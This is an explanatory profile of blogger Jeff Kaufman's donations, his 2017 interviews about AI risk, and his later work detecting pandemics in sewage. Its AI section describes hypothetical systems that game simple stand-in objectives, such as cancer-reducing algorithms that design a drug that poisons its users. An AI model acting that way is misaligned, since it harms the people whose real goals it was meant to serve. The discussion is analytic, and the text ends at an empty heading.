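# Jeff Kaufman's blog and donation reports: earning to give, AI risk and biosecurity, 2009 to 2026

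## Earning to give and publishing the accounts, 2008 to 2022

Jeff Kaufman is a software engineer in Boston who has blogged about giving and many other subjects since 2009. His wife, Julia Wise, trained as a social worker and later joined the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They have given away about half of their income in most years since 2012 and put the figures online. Both belong to effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money or work does the most good. From 2008 to 2022 they reported gifts of about $2.1 million on income of about $4.4 million. Most of that income was Kaufman's pay as a programmer, and for most of the period he was *earning to give*, which means choosing a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. In 2022 he left Google to work on detecting pandemics, and by 2025 the couple were funding AI policy groups and political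 candidates.

Kaufman (2013), in *My Effective Altruism Timeline*, traces his start to conversations with Wise from late 2007, when she warned him that her views on charity might make it hard for them to live together. At the end of 2008 he read Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), which argues that people have a duty to prevent serious suffering when they can do so without a comparable sacrifice. He sent his first donation, to Oxfam, in April 2009, assuming that a good organisation would set its own priorities well. Two months later Wise found the website of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends global health programmes, and emailed him that its top-rated charity was said to save a life for about $1,000. Kaufman replied that cost per life saved lets a donor compare charities, but that it only works for direct measures such as vaccination and is much too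 hard to calculate for education or agricultural research. He came to accept GiveWell's approach over the next two years.

In 2010 an acquaintance put Kaufman in touch with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and was then trying to gather a community of such donors. Kaufman found the idea of a community strange, but by September 2011 he and Wise were hosting a meetup. Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, was still choosing among "Optimal Philanthropy", "Efficient Charity" and half a dozen other names, and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By early 2013 "Effective Altruism" was the accepted name. Kaufman (2023), in *When Did EA Start?*, judged that there was no movement at the beginning of 2008 and that there was one by 2012, so the couple made their first gifts while it was forming.

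Kaufman funded his donations through his jobs. According to his résumé, he worked on language-processing software at BBN Technologies from September 2008, moved to CogoLabs, which builds new web businesses, in December 2010, and joined Google in April 2012 to write software that speeds up web pages. In January 2017 he left for Wave, where he helped build a system for sending money by mobile phone in Ethiopia. According to *More Than Most*, a Swarthmore College profile from that year, he had been wondering whether he could do more to improve other people's lives. Wave laid him off in June. He spent part of the summer looking into AI risk, then returned to Google in September to work on advertising and stayed until June 2022.

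### The case for earning to give

In *History of "Earning to Give"*, Kaufman (2012) described earning to give as the claim that educated people in rich countries can generally do the most good by maximising their pay and giving a large part of it to effective charities. He traced the idea as far back as a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik, *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*. Kaufman was more cautious on his summary page, *Earning to Give* (2012), where he called it "a strong option" for a professional in the first world.

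The argument starts from how cheaply the best charities can help. In his talk *Why Global Poverty?*, Kaufman (2015) cited GiveWell's very rough estimate of $2,300 per life saved with bednets. That year the couple gave $84,152 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes the nets. By GiveWell's estimate, that would save about 37 lives.

The other half of the argument, which Kaufman set out in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where he wrote as cbr (2015), is about pay. Someone who earns $50,000 can give at most $50,000. If the same person could find a job at $150,000, they could give $75,000 and still live on more than they earn now. A reader suggested that instead of taking a $30,000 job at a non-profit, someone could earn $150,000 and donate $60,000, so that the non-profit could hire two people. Kaufman replied that the case for earning to give gets stronger the more a person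 can earn, but that the choice depends on skills and talents. Elsewhere in the session, he noted that most people are already trying to earn as much as they can.

The reader's calculation works only if the non-profit can find two people as good as the donor at that wage. This hardly matters for a charity that spends extra money mostly on nets, but the case for earning to give is weaker for research or for starting a new organisation, where finding such people matters a great deal.

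### The ledger

*Donations* lists every gift Kaufman and Wise make. Kaufman writes there that because they advocate giving, they want to be transparent about their own. On Reddit he added that if everyone gives privately, nobody can tell what is normal ("Should I give 3%? 10%? 30%?").

Each entry has a date, an amount and a recipient, and a summary divides the year's gifts by the couple's adjusted gross income, a pre-tax figure from their US tax return. In *Giving Half*, Kaufman (2014) announced a flat target of 50% from that year, replacing complicated rules that applied some percentages to income before tax and others to income after it. He then recalculated the older figures using pre-tax income, which makes them look smaller. This is why The Life You Can Save's *The Joys of Giving Large* credited the couple with giving nearly 60% of their after-tax income, although the ledger has no year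 above 54% before 2023. The formal pledge stayed at 30%, because Kaufman did not expect programmers' wages to stay so high.

The totals exclude other people's money, including employers' matching gifts, such as a $34,081 match from Facebook in 2021. Gifts in early January sometimes count towards the year before. Giving half of a year's income is difficult because the exact amount isn't known until the tax return is done. *2014 Donations* (Kaufman, 2014) mentions a reminder he set for the morning of 31 December in case more income turned up, and the ledger lists a gift of $6,443 on that date. In later years he had an accountant estimate his income.

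The last two columns below come from adding up the individual entries.

| Year | Adjusted gross income | Gifts | Share of income | Global health and poverty | EA community building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $86,000 | $27,809 | 32% | $27,809 | $0 |
| 2012 | $102,000 | $49,934 | 49% | $24,681 | $25,253 |
| 2014 | $256,000 | $128,556 | 50% | $68,556 | $60,000 |
| 2018 | $407,000 | $209,585 | 51% | $106,565 | $103,020 |
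| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2022 | $369,000 | $183,000 | 50% | $62,000 | $121,000 |

All of the couple's gifts from 2008 to 2010, $74,575 in total, went to Oxfam America, where Wise worked for much of that time. Wise recalls in *Donations and budgeting 15 years in* that at the end of 2008, when she made about $21,000 a year and Kaufman about $65,000, they resolved to donate all of her salary and half of his. They had forgotten about taxes, and managed 32%. Their last gift to Oxfam, $10,000 in October 2010, was restricted to monitoring and evaluation. They had met Oxfam's staff and concluded that it spent too little on finding out what worked, so they used the restriction to show that they wanted more of this work. They later stopped trying to influence charities this way and looked for organisations that already shared their views.

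The ledger lists zero donations for 2011. According to its footnote, the gap ran from autumn 2010 to spring 2012. Kaufman's timeline attributes it to Wise saving for social work school and to his own move to a job that meant donating later. The break also made it easier to stop giving to Oxfam. When they resumed in January 2012, they gave to GiveWell's top charity.

Income then rose from $102,000 in 2012 to $244,000 in 2013, as Kaufman moved to Google and Wise finished her degree. The share donated dipped to 41% that year, then stayed between 47% and 54%, even through the break at Wave. Kaufman had cut the target to 30% in January 2017 because he was moving to direct work, which means working on a problem rather than funding others to do so. He restored the target when he returned to Google. Kaufman (2017) writes in *2017 Donations* that this meant borrowing for a few months, because much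 of his pay was in stock that he would not start to receive for a year.

### Half to global health, half to the movement

Between 2012 and 2021 the couple gave about $936,000 to global health and poverty and about $922,000 to EA community building, the groups that spread and organise effective altruism. Community building's share stayed between 46% and 52% every year. The health and poverty money went mainly to the Against Malaria Foundation, the Malaria Consortium's programme of preventive malaria drugs, and GiveWell's own funds. The community-building money went first to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, then to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which received about $195,000 from 2013 to 2015. From 2016 it went to pooled funds instead, the last of which was the EA Infrastructure Fund. In 2022 about two-thirds of the couple's donations went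 to that fund.

The ledger lists no gifts in these years to AI safety groups or to funds dedicated to the long-term future. The pooled community funds chose their own grantees, and the ledger does not record who received that money.

Kaufman explained the even split several times, and the explanation shifted a little. In 2014 he described balancing direct help against "spreading the idea that it's important to help people". The 2015 talk has the fullest argument. Recruiting more effective altruists brings in more money and more people for every good cause, though it is hard to tell what made the difference for any one recruit. But a movement cannot just grow for years and then turn to helping, because by then it will have optimised itself for growth. So it has to do both at once. By 2017 Kaufman was calling the second half "more speculative options", a wider category, and planned to put part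 of it into a friend's early-stage project. (No such entry appears in the ledger for 2017 or 2018.)

This is a decent argument for funding both, but not for splitting the money evenly. If a dollar spent on recruitment brought in several dollars for bednets, a donor who cared only about results should have put far more than half into recruitment, at least until the returns fell. If it brought in less than a dollar, the donor should have put in close to nothing. An even split makes more sense as a hedge by people who could not measure the return and did not want to rely on it entirely. The couple also had a conflict of interest to manage once Wise worked for the Centre. When they asked the Centre in 2017 whether they could fund the friend's project through it, Kaufman wrote that they were trying to approach it as community members and not as staff.

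### What they kept

Alongside the ledger, Kaufman published a review of the household's spending every two years from 2014. Kaufman (2022) explains in *Spending Update 2022* that he does this to answer people's questions, give others a sense of what things cost, and help the couple notice if their spending is drifting in ways they might not want. Each review breaks a typical month into categories such as taxes, food and savings. For the first 13 years the couple tracked every dollar, and each had a weekly allowance for optional purchases, which rose from $27 to $55. They had stopped tracking every dollar by *Spending Update 2020* (Kaufman, 2020), so the later figures for small items are estimates.

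As the couple's income rose, giving a fixed share of it became less of a sacrifice. After donations, they kept about $52,000 before tax in 2012 and about $382,000 in 2021, which left more than $210,000 after some $168,000 in taxes. Monthly donations rose from $12,200 in the 2016 review to $33,000 in the 2022 review, while monthly savings rose from $1,500 to $6,500. Wise calls the half they keep "an absurd amount of money" and says they could donate more. They stayed at 50% as a compromise between her wish to give as much as possible and Kaufman's preference not to go higher.

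### Press attention and objections

By 2015 the New York Times, the Guardian, the Daily Mail, the Boston Globe and Quartz had all covered the couple. CBS News' *Family Gives Away Half Their Income To Help Others* reported that they earned about $250,000, gave away more than $128,000, and had no car or big television. The Life You Can Save put their spending on themselves at little more than $15,000 a year. That fits Kaufman's forecast for 2014 that spending would be 6% of income, with taxes and savings counted separately.

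CBS described all this as a lot of sacrifice. Wise told its reporter that they had enough "to feel we are doing fine", and wrote on her own blog that spending more would probably not make them noticeably happier. Other people complained that there was too little sacrifice. Kaufman (2013), in *Altruism isn't about sacrifice*, quotes a critic of Singer who saw effective altruism as a way for comfortable Westerners to buy absolution by direct debit without changing their behaviour. Kaufman replied that the critic used "altruism" to mean giving something up for others' benefit, while he himself used it to mean working for others' benefit, and that helping more while sacrificing less would be better. That seems right, but it does not address the critic's other point, that people should also be kinder to those they find irritating.

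A Reddit commenter objected from the opposite side that once you accept this kind of altruism, no gift is ever enough, and every pizza is a child who died of malaria. Kaufman answered in one line that this was letting the perfect be the enemy of the good. That is a thin reply to a serious problem in Singer's argument, which has no natural stopping point. The couple's real answer was the 50% rule, which set by agreement how much they would give and left them free to spend the rest.

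Some object that only a privileged few can give like this. Kaufman (2015), in *The Privilege of Earning To Give*, agreed. His race, gender and parents' money had all helped him into programming, and his nationality had helped most, since someone at the US poverty line earns more than 90% of the world, even after adjusting for prices. He argued that since he could not give these advantages back, the best he could do was use them for others. He also wrote that the best response to privilege is to fix the situation that produced it. By that standard bednets are an odd choice, because they save lives but do little about the causes of the income gap between a programmer in Boston and a farmer in Malawi.

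A donor who works for a large company adds to whatever harm the company does, and from 2017 Kaufman's job was to help Google show advertisements. Kaufman's index of posts on giving lists *Value of Working in Ads?*, from April 2019. Answering that question requires an estimate of the harm as well as the size of the gifts.

The objection that eventually persuaded him came from within effective altruism, which Kaufman (2015), in *Giving vs doing*, observed was shifting its focus from giving money to doing the work. Four years later he was still unsure which he should do. On 3 December 2019 the couple's total donations to GiveWell's top charities and the growth of the movement reached a million dollars, with a donation timed to the second to get Facebook's matching funds. Including donations to Oxfam, they had passed a million in 2018. He had once thought a million was a good goal for a lifetime.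 Kaufman (2019), in *One Million Dollars*, declined to set another goal because it might keep him earning to give after that had stopped making sense.

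## Global poverty or existential risk: the arguments of 2015 and 2017

Many effective altruists think the most important use of money is to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or have its prospects permanently ruined. Kaufman disagreed for years, mainly because he thought nobody could tell whether work on AI risk was doing any good. He argued this at a conference in 2015. In July 2017, between his jobs at Wave and Google, he asked researchers about AI risk and came away undecided.

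### The 2015 talk

Kaufman wrote "Why Global Poverty?", his talk at the conference Effective Altruism Global, in the roughly two hours before he gave it. The organisers had asked him at short notice to fill in for someone else, and he had assumed they wanted him on a panel. He says the version on his blog is probably closer to what he thinks than what he said aloud, though not as well grounded as he would like. The text is therefore a fair guide to his view in 2015, but he may have left some gaps only because he was in a hurry.

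Kaufman's argument starts by comparing the cost of saving lives in rich and poor countries. Britain's National Health Service would pay up to about $50,000 for a treatment that gives someone a year of healthy life, and US agencies would accept costs of $7.9 million to $9.4 million to prevent one death. He compared these with GiveWell's rough estimates of $2,300 per life saved with bednets and $75 per healthy year of life from deworming tablets. By these figures, a dollar goes more than 600 times as far on deworming as at the British limit, and more than 3,000 times as far on bednets as at the US limit. Kaufman noticed that the rich-country figures are inconsistent, since $9 million per life and $50,000 per year imply a lifespan of 180 years, and he admitted that he didn't know why. Even if they were ten times too high, the gap would still be very large.

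That makes global poverty a very good cause, but Kaufman wanted to show that it was the best one. He imagined existential risks along a line, with asteroids at one end. Astronomers understand asteroids fairly well and governments already pay to track them, so another donor adds little. At the other end is an AI that destroys humanity through indifference. Few people were working on that risk and it had little funding, which is usually a sign that a donation can achieve a lot, but he worried that donors would have no way to know whether the work was succeeding.

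He thought this was a problem for charity in general. If you buy something for yourself and it's no good, you can complain or go to another shop, but if you buy it for a stranger far away, you may never learn that it failed to arrive. Kaufman said that people tend to go in random directions without feedback. A charity can restore some of that feedback by involving the people it serves, by giving them cash and letting them choose, or by running experiments.

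He saw no such fix for mathematical work on AI safety. Researchers could decide that a safe AI needs certain properties, prove theorems that should help achieve those properties, and win the respect of other mathematicians. But if they had chosen the wrong theorems, he wrote, "Everything will still seem like it's going well."

Kaufman discussed animal charities more briefly. Their donors can also get good feedback, and he ranked these charities lower mainly because he thinks humans matter much more. He added that, unlike a pig, a child cured of worms will go on to earn more and help others. He conceded in a footnote that the same reasoning favours charities in rich countries, though not by nearly enough to matter.

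### The case for existential risk

People who put existential risk first usually start from the number of future lives at stake. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. At $2,300 per life, $1 million spent on bednets saves about 435 people. The same million spent on preventing extinction would do more good in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 23 trillion. On this view, feedback is worth having, but a donor should not give up a benefit that large to get it. People often have to act on reasoning alone, especially when they have only one chance to get something right.

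This is a strong argument if future lives count as much as present ones, but it doesn't remove Kaufman's worry. Nobody can measure a change of one in 23 trillion, and without feedback a donor can't be sure the change is in the right direction. A badly run project, for example, might make things worse by putting good scientists off the subject, and multiplying by 10<sup>16</sup> magnifies that harm as much as it would a benefit.

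A better reply is that if nobody knows how to tell useful work on existential risk from useless work, finding out is worth funding. Kaufman partly recognized this in 2015. He thought there might be a "sweet spot" of risks that governments overlook and donors could still make progress on, and he asked the audience for candidates. He didn't consider paying someone to look for them, as he acknowledged in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (Kaufman, 2022).

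### Asking the researchers

Two years later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (Kaufman, 2017), Kaufman set out to investigate why people who wanted to prioritise AI risk were so far from the mainstream view in machine learning (ML) that nobody could usefully work on it, at least not yet. He planned to spend about a month on the question and applied for a grant. He had already read nearly all the suggested material by word count, but only two-thirds by title, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is so long.

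Kaufman published eleven posts between 26 June and 27 July, and in September he thanked 15 people by name and several more who had spoken anonymously. He let each interviewee decide whether he could publish a write-up, with or without their name, and they could change their minds after seeing a draft. One did, after a lot of back and forth. He published three named interviews, with Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, and two computer science professors, Michael Littman of Brown and Bryce Wiedenbeck of Swarthmore.

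A week into the project, Kaufman listed the three main views he saw in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017). They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across the full range of mental work.

- AGI is too far away for anyone to know what it will be like, so nobody can make progress on its safety now. He thought most ML researchers held this view.
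- AGI may come soon from systems like the current ones, or else lessons from current systems will carry over to it, so researchers should make today's systems safer. This was especially common among people working on AGI.
- Safe AGI requires a solid theory of what intelligence is and how to make decisions. Kaufman associated this view mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and found it relatively popular among effective altruists.

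He thought they disagreed mostly about whether AGI would resemble current systems, whether theory could advance without constant testing on real ones, and whether anyone could trust a system without a proof that it was safe.

Amodei had already changed Kaufman's mind about whether altruists needed to pay for AI safety research. Kaufman had wondered why they did, since companies want their AI systems to do what they are told. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei answered that work on safety and on understanding how systems reach their answers is difficult and brings benefits mostly in the long run, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. He also said there were far more promising research directions than researchers, so a lot depended on what those researchers happened to find interesting.

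Kaufman had more trouble finding a believable account of how a disaster would happen. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017) collects the stories he had come across, including Bostrom's AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories and a handwriting robot that kills everyone so it can keep writing notes. In another, a company tells its algorithms to reduce cancer, and they design a popular drug that prevents cancer for years and then poisons everyone who took it. The stories all seemed "kind of silly" to Kaufman, because a critic could always ask why nobody would just do something to prevent the disaster. He said it was very easy to come up with examples for other existential risks.

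Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a less dramatic version in a comment that Kaufman later quoted. Many things people care about are very hard to turn into precise objectives, and a capable system can game any simple stand-in for them. People might then end up in an increasingly complex world "driven by completely alien values". The cancer story has the same structure, since its objective counted cases of cancer but not whether the patients survived. Christiano's version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a single absurd decision. But it includes no estimate of how soon any of this might happen, and many of the people Kaufman was talking to disagreed about that.

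### The wrong guess and the bet

In *Technical Distance to AGI* (11 July 2017), Kaufman suggested that most of the disagreement among ML researchers might come down to how likely they thought it was that AGI would arrive soon and look a lot like current systems. He guessed that if current systems had a 10% chance of leading to AGI within ten years, most of the people he had talked to would call safety research on those systems very important. If the chance were below 1%, he guessed they would find the research interesting and useful for today, but not important for altruistic reasons. He planned to ask each of them whether this captured their view and what they thought the chance was.

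A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he said the guess was incorrect and recommended the comments Christiano and Amodei had left on it. He didn't propose another single cause. His interview with Littman had already given him a reason to doubt the guess. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Kaufman recounts asking what people should work on if AGI needed only a lot more engineering on current techniques. Littman found this hard to imagine, but thought that even then he probably wouldn't put loss of control among the most urgent problems. Timing did matter to Amodei, who thought the risk would be much higher if AGI came quickly, because researchers would have had less time to learn how to give AI systems complex goals. So timing explained part of the disagreement, but people who agreed about it could still differ on what to do.

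In the same update, Kaufman mentioned a bet with someone called Dave, at odds of 1:9, on "whether we'll have driverless cars in the next 10 years". At those odds, one side risks $1 to win $9 and breaks even on average if it has a 10% chance of being right. Kaufman didn't say there which side he took, how much they bet or what would count as having driverless cars.

The bet has about seven months left, ending in July 2027, and the outcome may depend on how "driverless car" is defined. David Zipper (2026) reports in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that Waymo had autonomous taxis in San Francisco in December 2025. Driverless cars are already here if a taxi service in a few cities is enough, but they may not arrive in time if they have to be able to drive anywhere a person can. Christiano made similar bets on a stricter test: whether people could hail a driverless car in ten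 US cities by July 2023. He lost, and wrote in *self driving car bets* that he had underestimated the gap by looking at the problem from outside.

### Theory or existing systems

MIRI's main programme, which it called Agent Foundations, aimed at "highly reliable agents", meaning AI systems whose reasoning and decisions people understand well enough to trust. Kaufman thought the best summary of the case for it came from Daniel Dewey of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder that had given MIRI a grant despite strong reservations about its research. Dewey's version goes roughly like this:

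1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. So the right way to build advanced AI is to understand it deeply first, starting with that account.

Dewey added that the case rests on the value of basic understanding for avoiding problems nobody has thought of yet, not on any particular way things could go wrong.

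The third step deserves the most scrutiny. If most mistakes show up early and engineers can fix them, AI is like other engineering and the theory can come later. MIRI's approach looks much better if one small mistake is fatal, because trial and error won't work then.

Littman, an ML professor, objected that the AI risk community was making deductions that fitted together but that nobody was testing in the world. He argued that since nobody could tell whether this was progress, it probably wasn't. He gave MIRI as an example, though he said he wasn't trying to single it out. Kaufman agreed with this argument, which was also the argument of the 2015 talk. He said that reading academic computer science papers had left him very sceptical that theory can advance an engineering field, except by consolidating what people already know.

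Littman's argument depends on the word "probably", though, and untested theory does sometimes turn out to matter. Alan Turing worked out what a general-purpose computer could and could not do in 1936, before anyone had built one. Kaufman also got MIRI's case mostly second-hand, since none of the interviewees he named worked there.

The other programme was safety research on existing ML systems. Kaufman's main reference for it was a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed five practical research problems about accidents, such as how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal. Amodei told Kaufman that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary ML even if nobody cared about the long term, because such work gives researchers an empirical feedback loop.

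Amodei's example was a system that learns its goal from people, who watch pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, so the system needs their judgement only when it is most uncertain. Researchers can see if this fails. Kaufman noted that Amodei's approach fitted his own objection from 2015.

But that feedback comes from today's systems, and it can't show whether the method will still work on AGI. Littman and Wiedenbeck both made this complaint. Littman was working on how to specify what people care about and thought it a great research problem, but he saw no long-term safety value in it because nobody knew what AGI would look like. Wiedenbeck, in *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017), thought the systems that lead to AGI would look very different from current ones. If they were right, this programme had the same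 problem Kaufman had found in MIRI's, though it also produced useful ML.

Kaufman therefore judged the value of this research separately for near and distant AGI. If AGI was near, he thought it very important to understand current systems and get them to do what people want, and the research was directly relevant. If AGI was distant, the case was "more complex and somewhat weaker". Early work can lay the groundwork for later work, but the research gets easier as the rest of the field advances, and early work may turn out not to apply. He leaned towards thinking that waiting was more efficient.

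Even with AGI far off, Kaufman saw value in building a field of researchers who would be ready when safety became urgent. He also worried that ML researchers might come to see safety as a subject for cranks. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) describes a researcher who had a very low opinion of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker, and of everything connected with him, including effective altruism. Kaufman had read that in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, heavy publicity before any scientific success had turned scientists in neighbouring fields against the work and kept talented people out. He thought the same could happen with superintelligence risk, so it would be a lot better for AI safety to develop within ML.

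### The September conclusion

The project ended early. By 18 July Kaufman felt he was getting diminishing returns. He had withdrawn his grant application after reaching the interview stage, and had found that he didn't enjoy this kind of work full time, especially alone. He began applying for jobs and put off the write-up until *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion* (2017), which he posted on 15 September. There he wrote "I'm not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized", but he wasn't convinced that it shouldn't be either. He thought people could come to understand the main questions better, but only with much deeper knowledge of ML than he had.

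He also thought the world was "still pretty far from AGI", in both time and the technical work required. He considered it useful to have some people working on AI safety but couldn't say how many. He thought most of the value for now was in building the field, so he leaned towards "slow consistent field growth", with the people best suited to the work joining it.

Kaufman left part of the question undecided because experts disagreed. He had heard some qualified people say that AI was overwhelmingly likely to go badly and others say that it was overwhelmingly likely to go well. He pointed out that this need not matter much, because many of the proposed precautions make sense as long as disaster is likely enough to be worth preventing. The harder disagreement was over whether present work would help at all, and he was reasonable not to claim he could settle it after a few weeks of interviews.

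His case for slow growth was weaker because it depended much more on his timeline, and he never put a number on "pretty far". By the thresholds he had suggested in July, a 10% chance of AGI from current systems within ten years would have made the research very important, and "pretty far" is compatible with 10%. He had also just said that experts disagreed about how capable AI would soon be and that he couldn't judge between them, which was a reason to take the possibility of near-term AGI seriously, as Amodei did.

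The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Growing the field too fast when AGI was distant would have meant that some researchers spent time on safety work that was mostly good ML research anyway, while growing it too slowly when AGI was near would have left too few trained people when they were needed. Kaufman's fear of a backlash is a reason to be careful about publicity, but not much of a reason to train ML safety researchers slowly. His own arguments therefore supported faster growth than he recommended.

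## Leaving Google for pandemic detection, 2022 to 2026

Kaufman left Google on 10 June 2022 and started the following Monday at the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a project that aimed to catch new pandemics early by reading the genetic material in sewage. In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) gave three reasons. Effective altruism had substantially more money than in 2017, so earning to give mattered less compared with doing the work. In several areas of existential risk, people could now tell whether they were making progress, which answered his main objection since 2015. And he had found a job in one of those areas that used his skills and was in person in Boston.

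The decision took ten weeks. In late March he talked with friends from the movement, one of whom worked at 80,000 Hours and later emailed him to suggest biosecurity. He spent April and May reading and asking for advice, and came to strongly consider three groups: the NAO, the vaccine start-up Alvea, and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. Over dinner on 23 May he realised that with three good options he was very unlikely to stay at Google. He gave notice the next day, eleven days before he chose the NAO.

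Kaufman had worried about pandemics for years. In a video interview, *Jeff Kaufman: Detecting Pandemics Before It's Too Late* (2026), he says he considered working on them in 2017 but concluded that a software engineer couldn't do much. By 2022 other people had worked out specific projects, some of which needed programmers who could handle very large amounts of data. In *Transcript: Building an Early Warning System for Pandemics* (2026), he recalls first coming across the idea of an early detection centre at the top of a list of biosecurity projects by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a grantmaker, and Ethan Alley, who ran Alvea. He thought it would be really good for some people to work on it. He also warns that his account is neater than what happened, which depended on mistakes, personality conflicts and luck.

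### How catastrophic risk came first

On 1 June, after giving notice but before choosing a job, Kaufman published a critique of his 2015 talk. He was now far more sceptical that governments would take care of the risks they understood, partly because he had watched them respond to a pandemic. He also reasoned that preventing a catastrophe benefits people in every country, so each government has too little incentive to pay for it.

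He thought his larger mistake was how he had applied a distinction between two phases of charitable work. Phase 1 is indirect work, such as exploring what might be worth doing or building a movement. Phase 2 improves the world directly, for example by handing out bednets or detecting outbreaks. In 2015 he had left out the search for promising work on existential risk. That search was a strong candidate for Phase 1, and it would probably have turned up direct work even better than the best options in global poverty.

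As far as Kaufman could tell, the solid projects on existential risk were short of people and limited in how fast they could grow. More funding wouldn't help them much, so he did not conclude that donors should move their money. But he thought someone leaving earning to give for direct work would probably do more good on existential risk than on global poverty, if the job suited them.

This is consistent, but Kaufman gave no estimate of how much any biosecurity project would reduce the risk, so a reader persuaded by his bednet figures in 2015 had nothing to compare them with. The funding was also less secure than it looked. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become one of effective altruism's largest funders, went bankrupt in November 2022. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) was less exposed, since it names Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as its main funder.

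### What the move cost in gifts

The couple gave $400,000 in 2021, Kaufman's last full year at Google, and $74,000 in 2023, his first full year at the NAO. That drop of $326,000, or more than 80%, overstates the usual gap because 2021 was an exceptional year for income. The 2023 total is about $136,000 less than the roughly $210,000 they gave in 2018. These figures also exclude salary sacrifice, the lower pay Kaufman has accepted from his new employer instead of donating to it.

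On money alone, Kaufman should have stayed at Google and funded someone else to do the work. In a hiring post from June, Kaufman (2026) offers $195,000 to $220,000 for a senior engineer. The $326,000 in lost donations would cover that salary with more than $100,000 left over, and the project has to pay Kaufman too. The switch makes sense if the NAO could not easily have found someone else as good, which is what he believed about such projects in 2022. Some evidence supports this. He went on to lead the team, and the 2026 post includes a $5,000 bonus for referring a successful candidate, which suggests that good engineers are still hard to find.

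Half of the 2021 gifts had gone to global health, so giving less meant less help for poor people who needed it immediately. In 2026, Kaufman described the move towards catastrophic risk as "kind of depressing" because it put more distance between him and the world's poorest people.

### Looking for a disease before anyone is ill

Doctors normally discover a new epidemic when they notice a cluster of patients with unusual symptoms. In *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens*, a talk to a chemical and biological defence conference, Kaufman (2024) explains that this fails if people pass on an infection long before they feel ill. The first cases then appear too late and too far apart for anyone to connect them, and by the time the clusters are large enough to notice, a very large share of the population already has the disease. Kaufman calls this a "stealth" pandemic. In the 2026 interview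 he ranks it as a greater concern than a highly visible disease, because people can at least start fighting a disease they know about.

The NAO's answer is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without anyone choosing in advance which organism to look for. The team collects wastewater and nasal swabs, extracts the DNA and RNA, and enriches the mixture for viruses. A sequencing machine then turns it into *reads*, short stretches of genetic code. Software searches these in several ways:

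- It matches reads against the known viruses that infect people.
- It looks for signs of genetic engineering, such as a read that is partly a known virus and partly something else.
- It tracks whether a sequence is becoming more common over time.
- In research that was still at an early stage in 2024, it tries to learn what normal samples contain well enough to flag anything unexpected.

Analysts then look at whatever the software has flagged.

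One wastewater sample can cover a whole city cheaply, but only a tiny fraction of its genetic material comes from viruses that infect people. Swabs contain far more of this viral material, but someone has to stand in a busy public place and ask people for them. In 2024 the samplers collected about 30 swabs an hour.

To test part of this system directly, the team added virus particles with engineered genomes to raw sewage and ran its search for engineered sequences on the result. With three different genomes, the software did 79% to 89% as well as an ideal detector. In a computer simulation with a wider range of viruses, the figure was 71%. Tests like these provide the kind of feedback that Kaufman had found missing from theoretical work on AI safety. They are limited, though, because the team chose the genomes itself and has never tested the system on a real case of the event it most wants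 to catch.

Kaufman also argues against studying viruses in nature to predict which ones could cause pandemics. He thinks that this might help if nature were the only threat, but that hostile people can also read the results, so it would make the world less safe. Metagenomic detection avoids most of this problem because it doesn't require a list of dangerous viruses.

### How many reads are enough?

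The arithmetic behind the system is simple:

*expected matching reads = reads sequenced × the pathogen's share of those reads*

Kaufman estimates in his talk that if 1% of a city's people caught covid in the last week, about one in ten million wastewater reads would come from the virus. The team was sequencing a typical sample to between one and two billion reads, so it could expect 100 to 200 from covid. At the list price he quotes, about $900 per billion reads, sequencing the sample would cost $900 to $1,800.

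Influenza is much harder to detect. Its share is ten to a hundred times lower, so the same sample would contain between one and 20 matching reads. At the low end of that range, the sample could miss the virus by chance. If the expected number is one and reads turn up independently, the probability of seeing none is e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%.

Swabs require far less sequencing. Kaufman estimates that if the same 1% of people caught covid that week, one read in 5,000 from a pool of 200 people's swabs would come from the virus. At that rate, getting 100 matches takes 500,000 reads, compared with a billion for wastewater.

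The system's sensitivity depends heavily on these shares, which are uncertain. The NAO first published its modelling of them in August 2023. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* reports that a paper building on that work later appeared in the *Lancet Microbe*. Nobody can know in advance what share a new virus would have. If covid and flu can differ by up to a hundredfold, any single figure for the system's sensitivity needs a wide margin of error.

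Catching an outbreak ten times earlier takes about ten times as much sequencing or swabbing. In 2024 Kaufman estimated that something like $10 million a year would pay for a system able to detect a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 had caught it, which in the United States would be about 340,000 people. This is late for an ordinary outbreak investigation, but very early for a disease that nobody would otherwise notice for months or years.

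### From proposal to network

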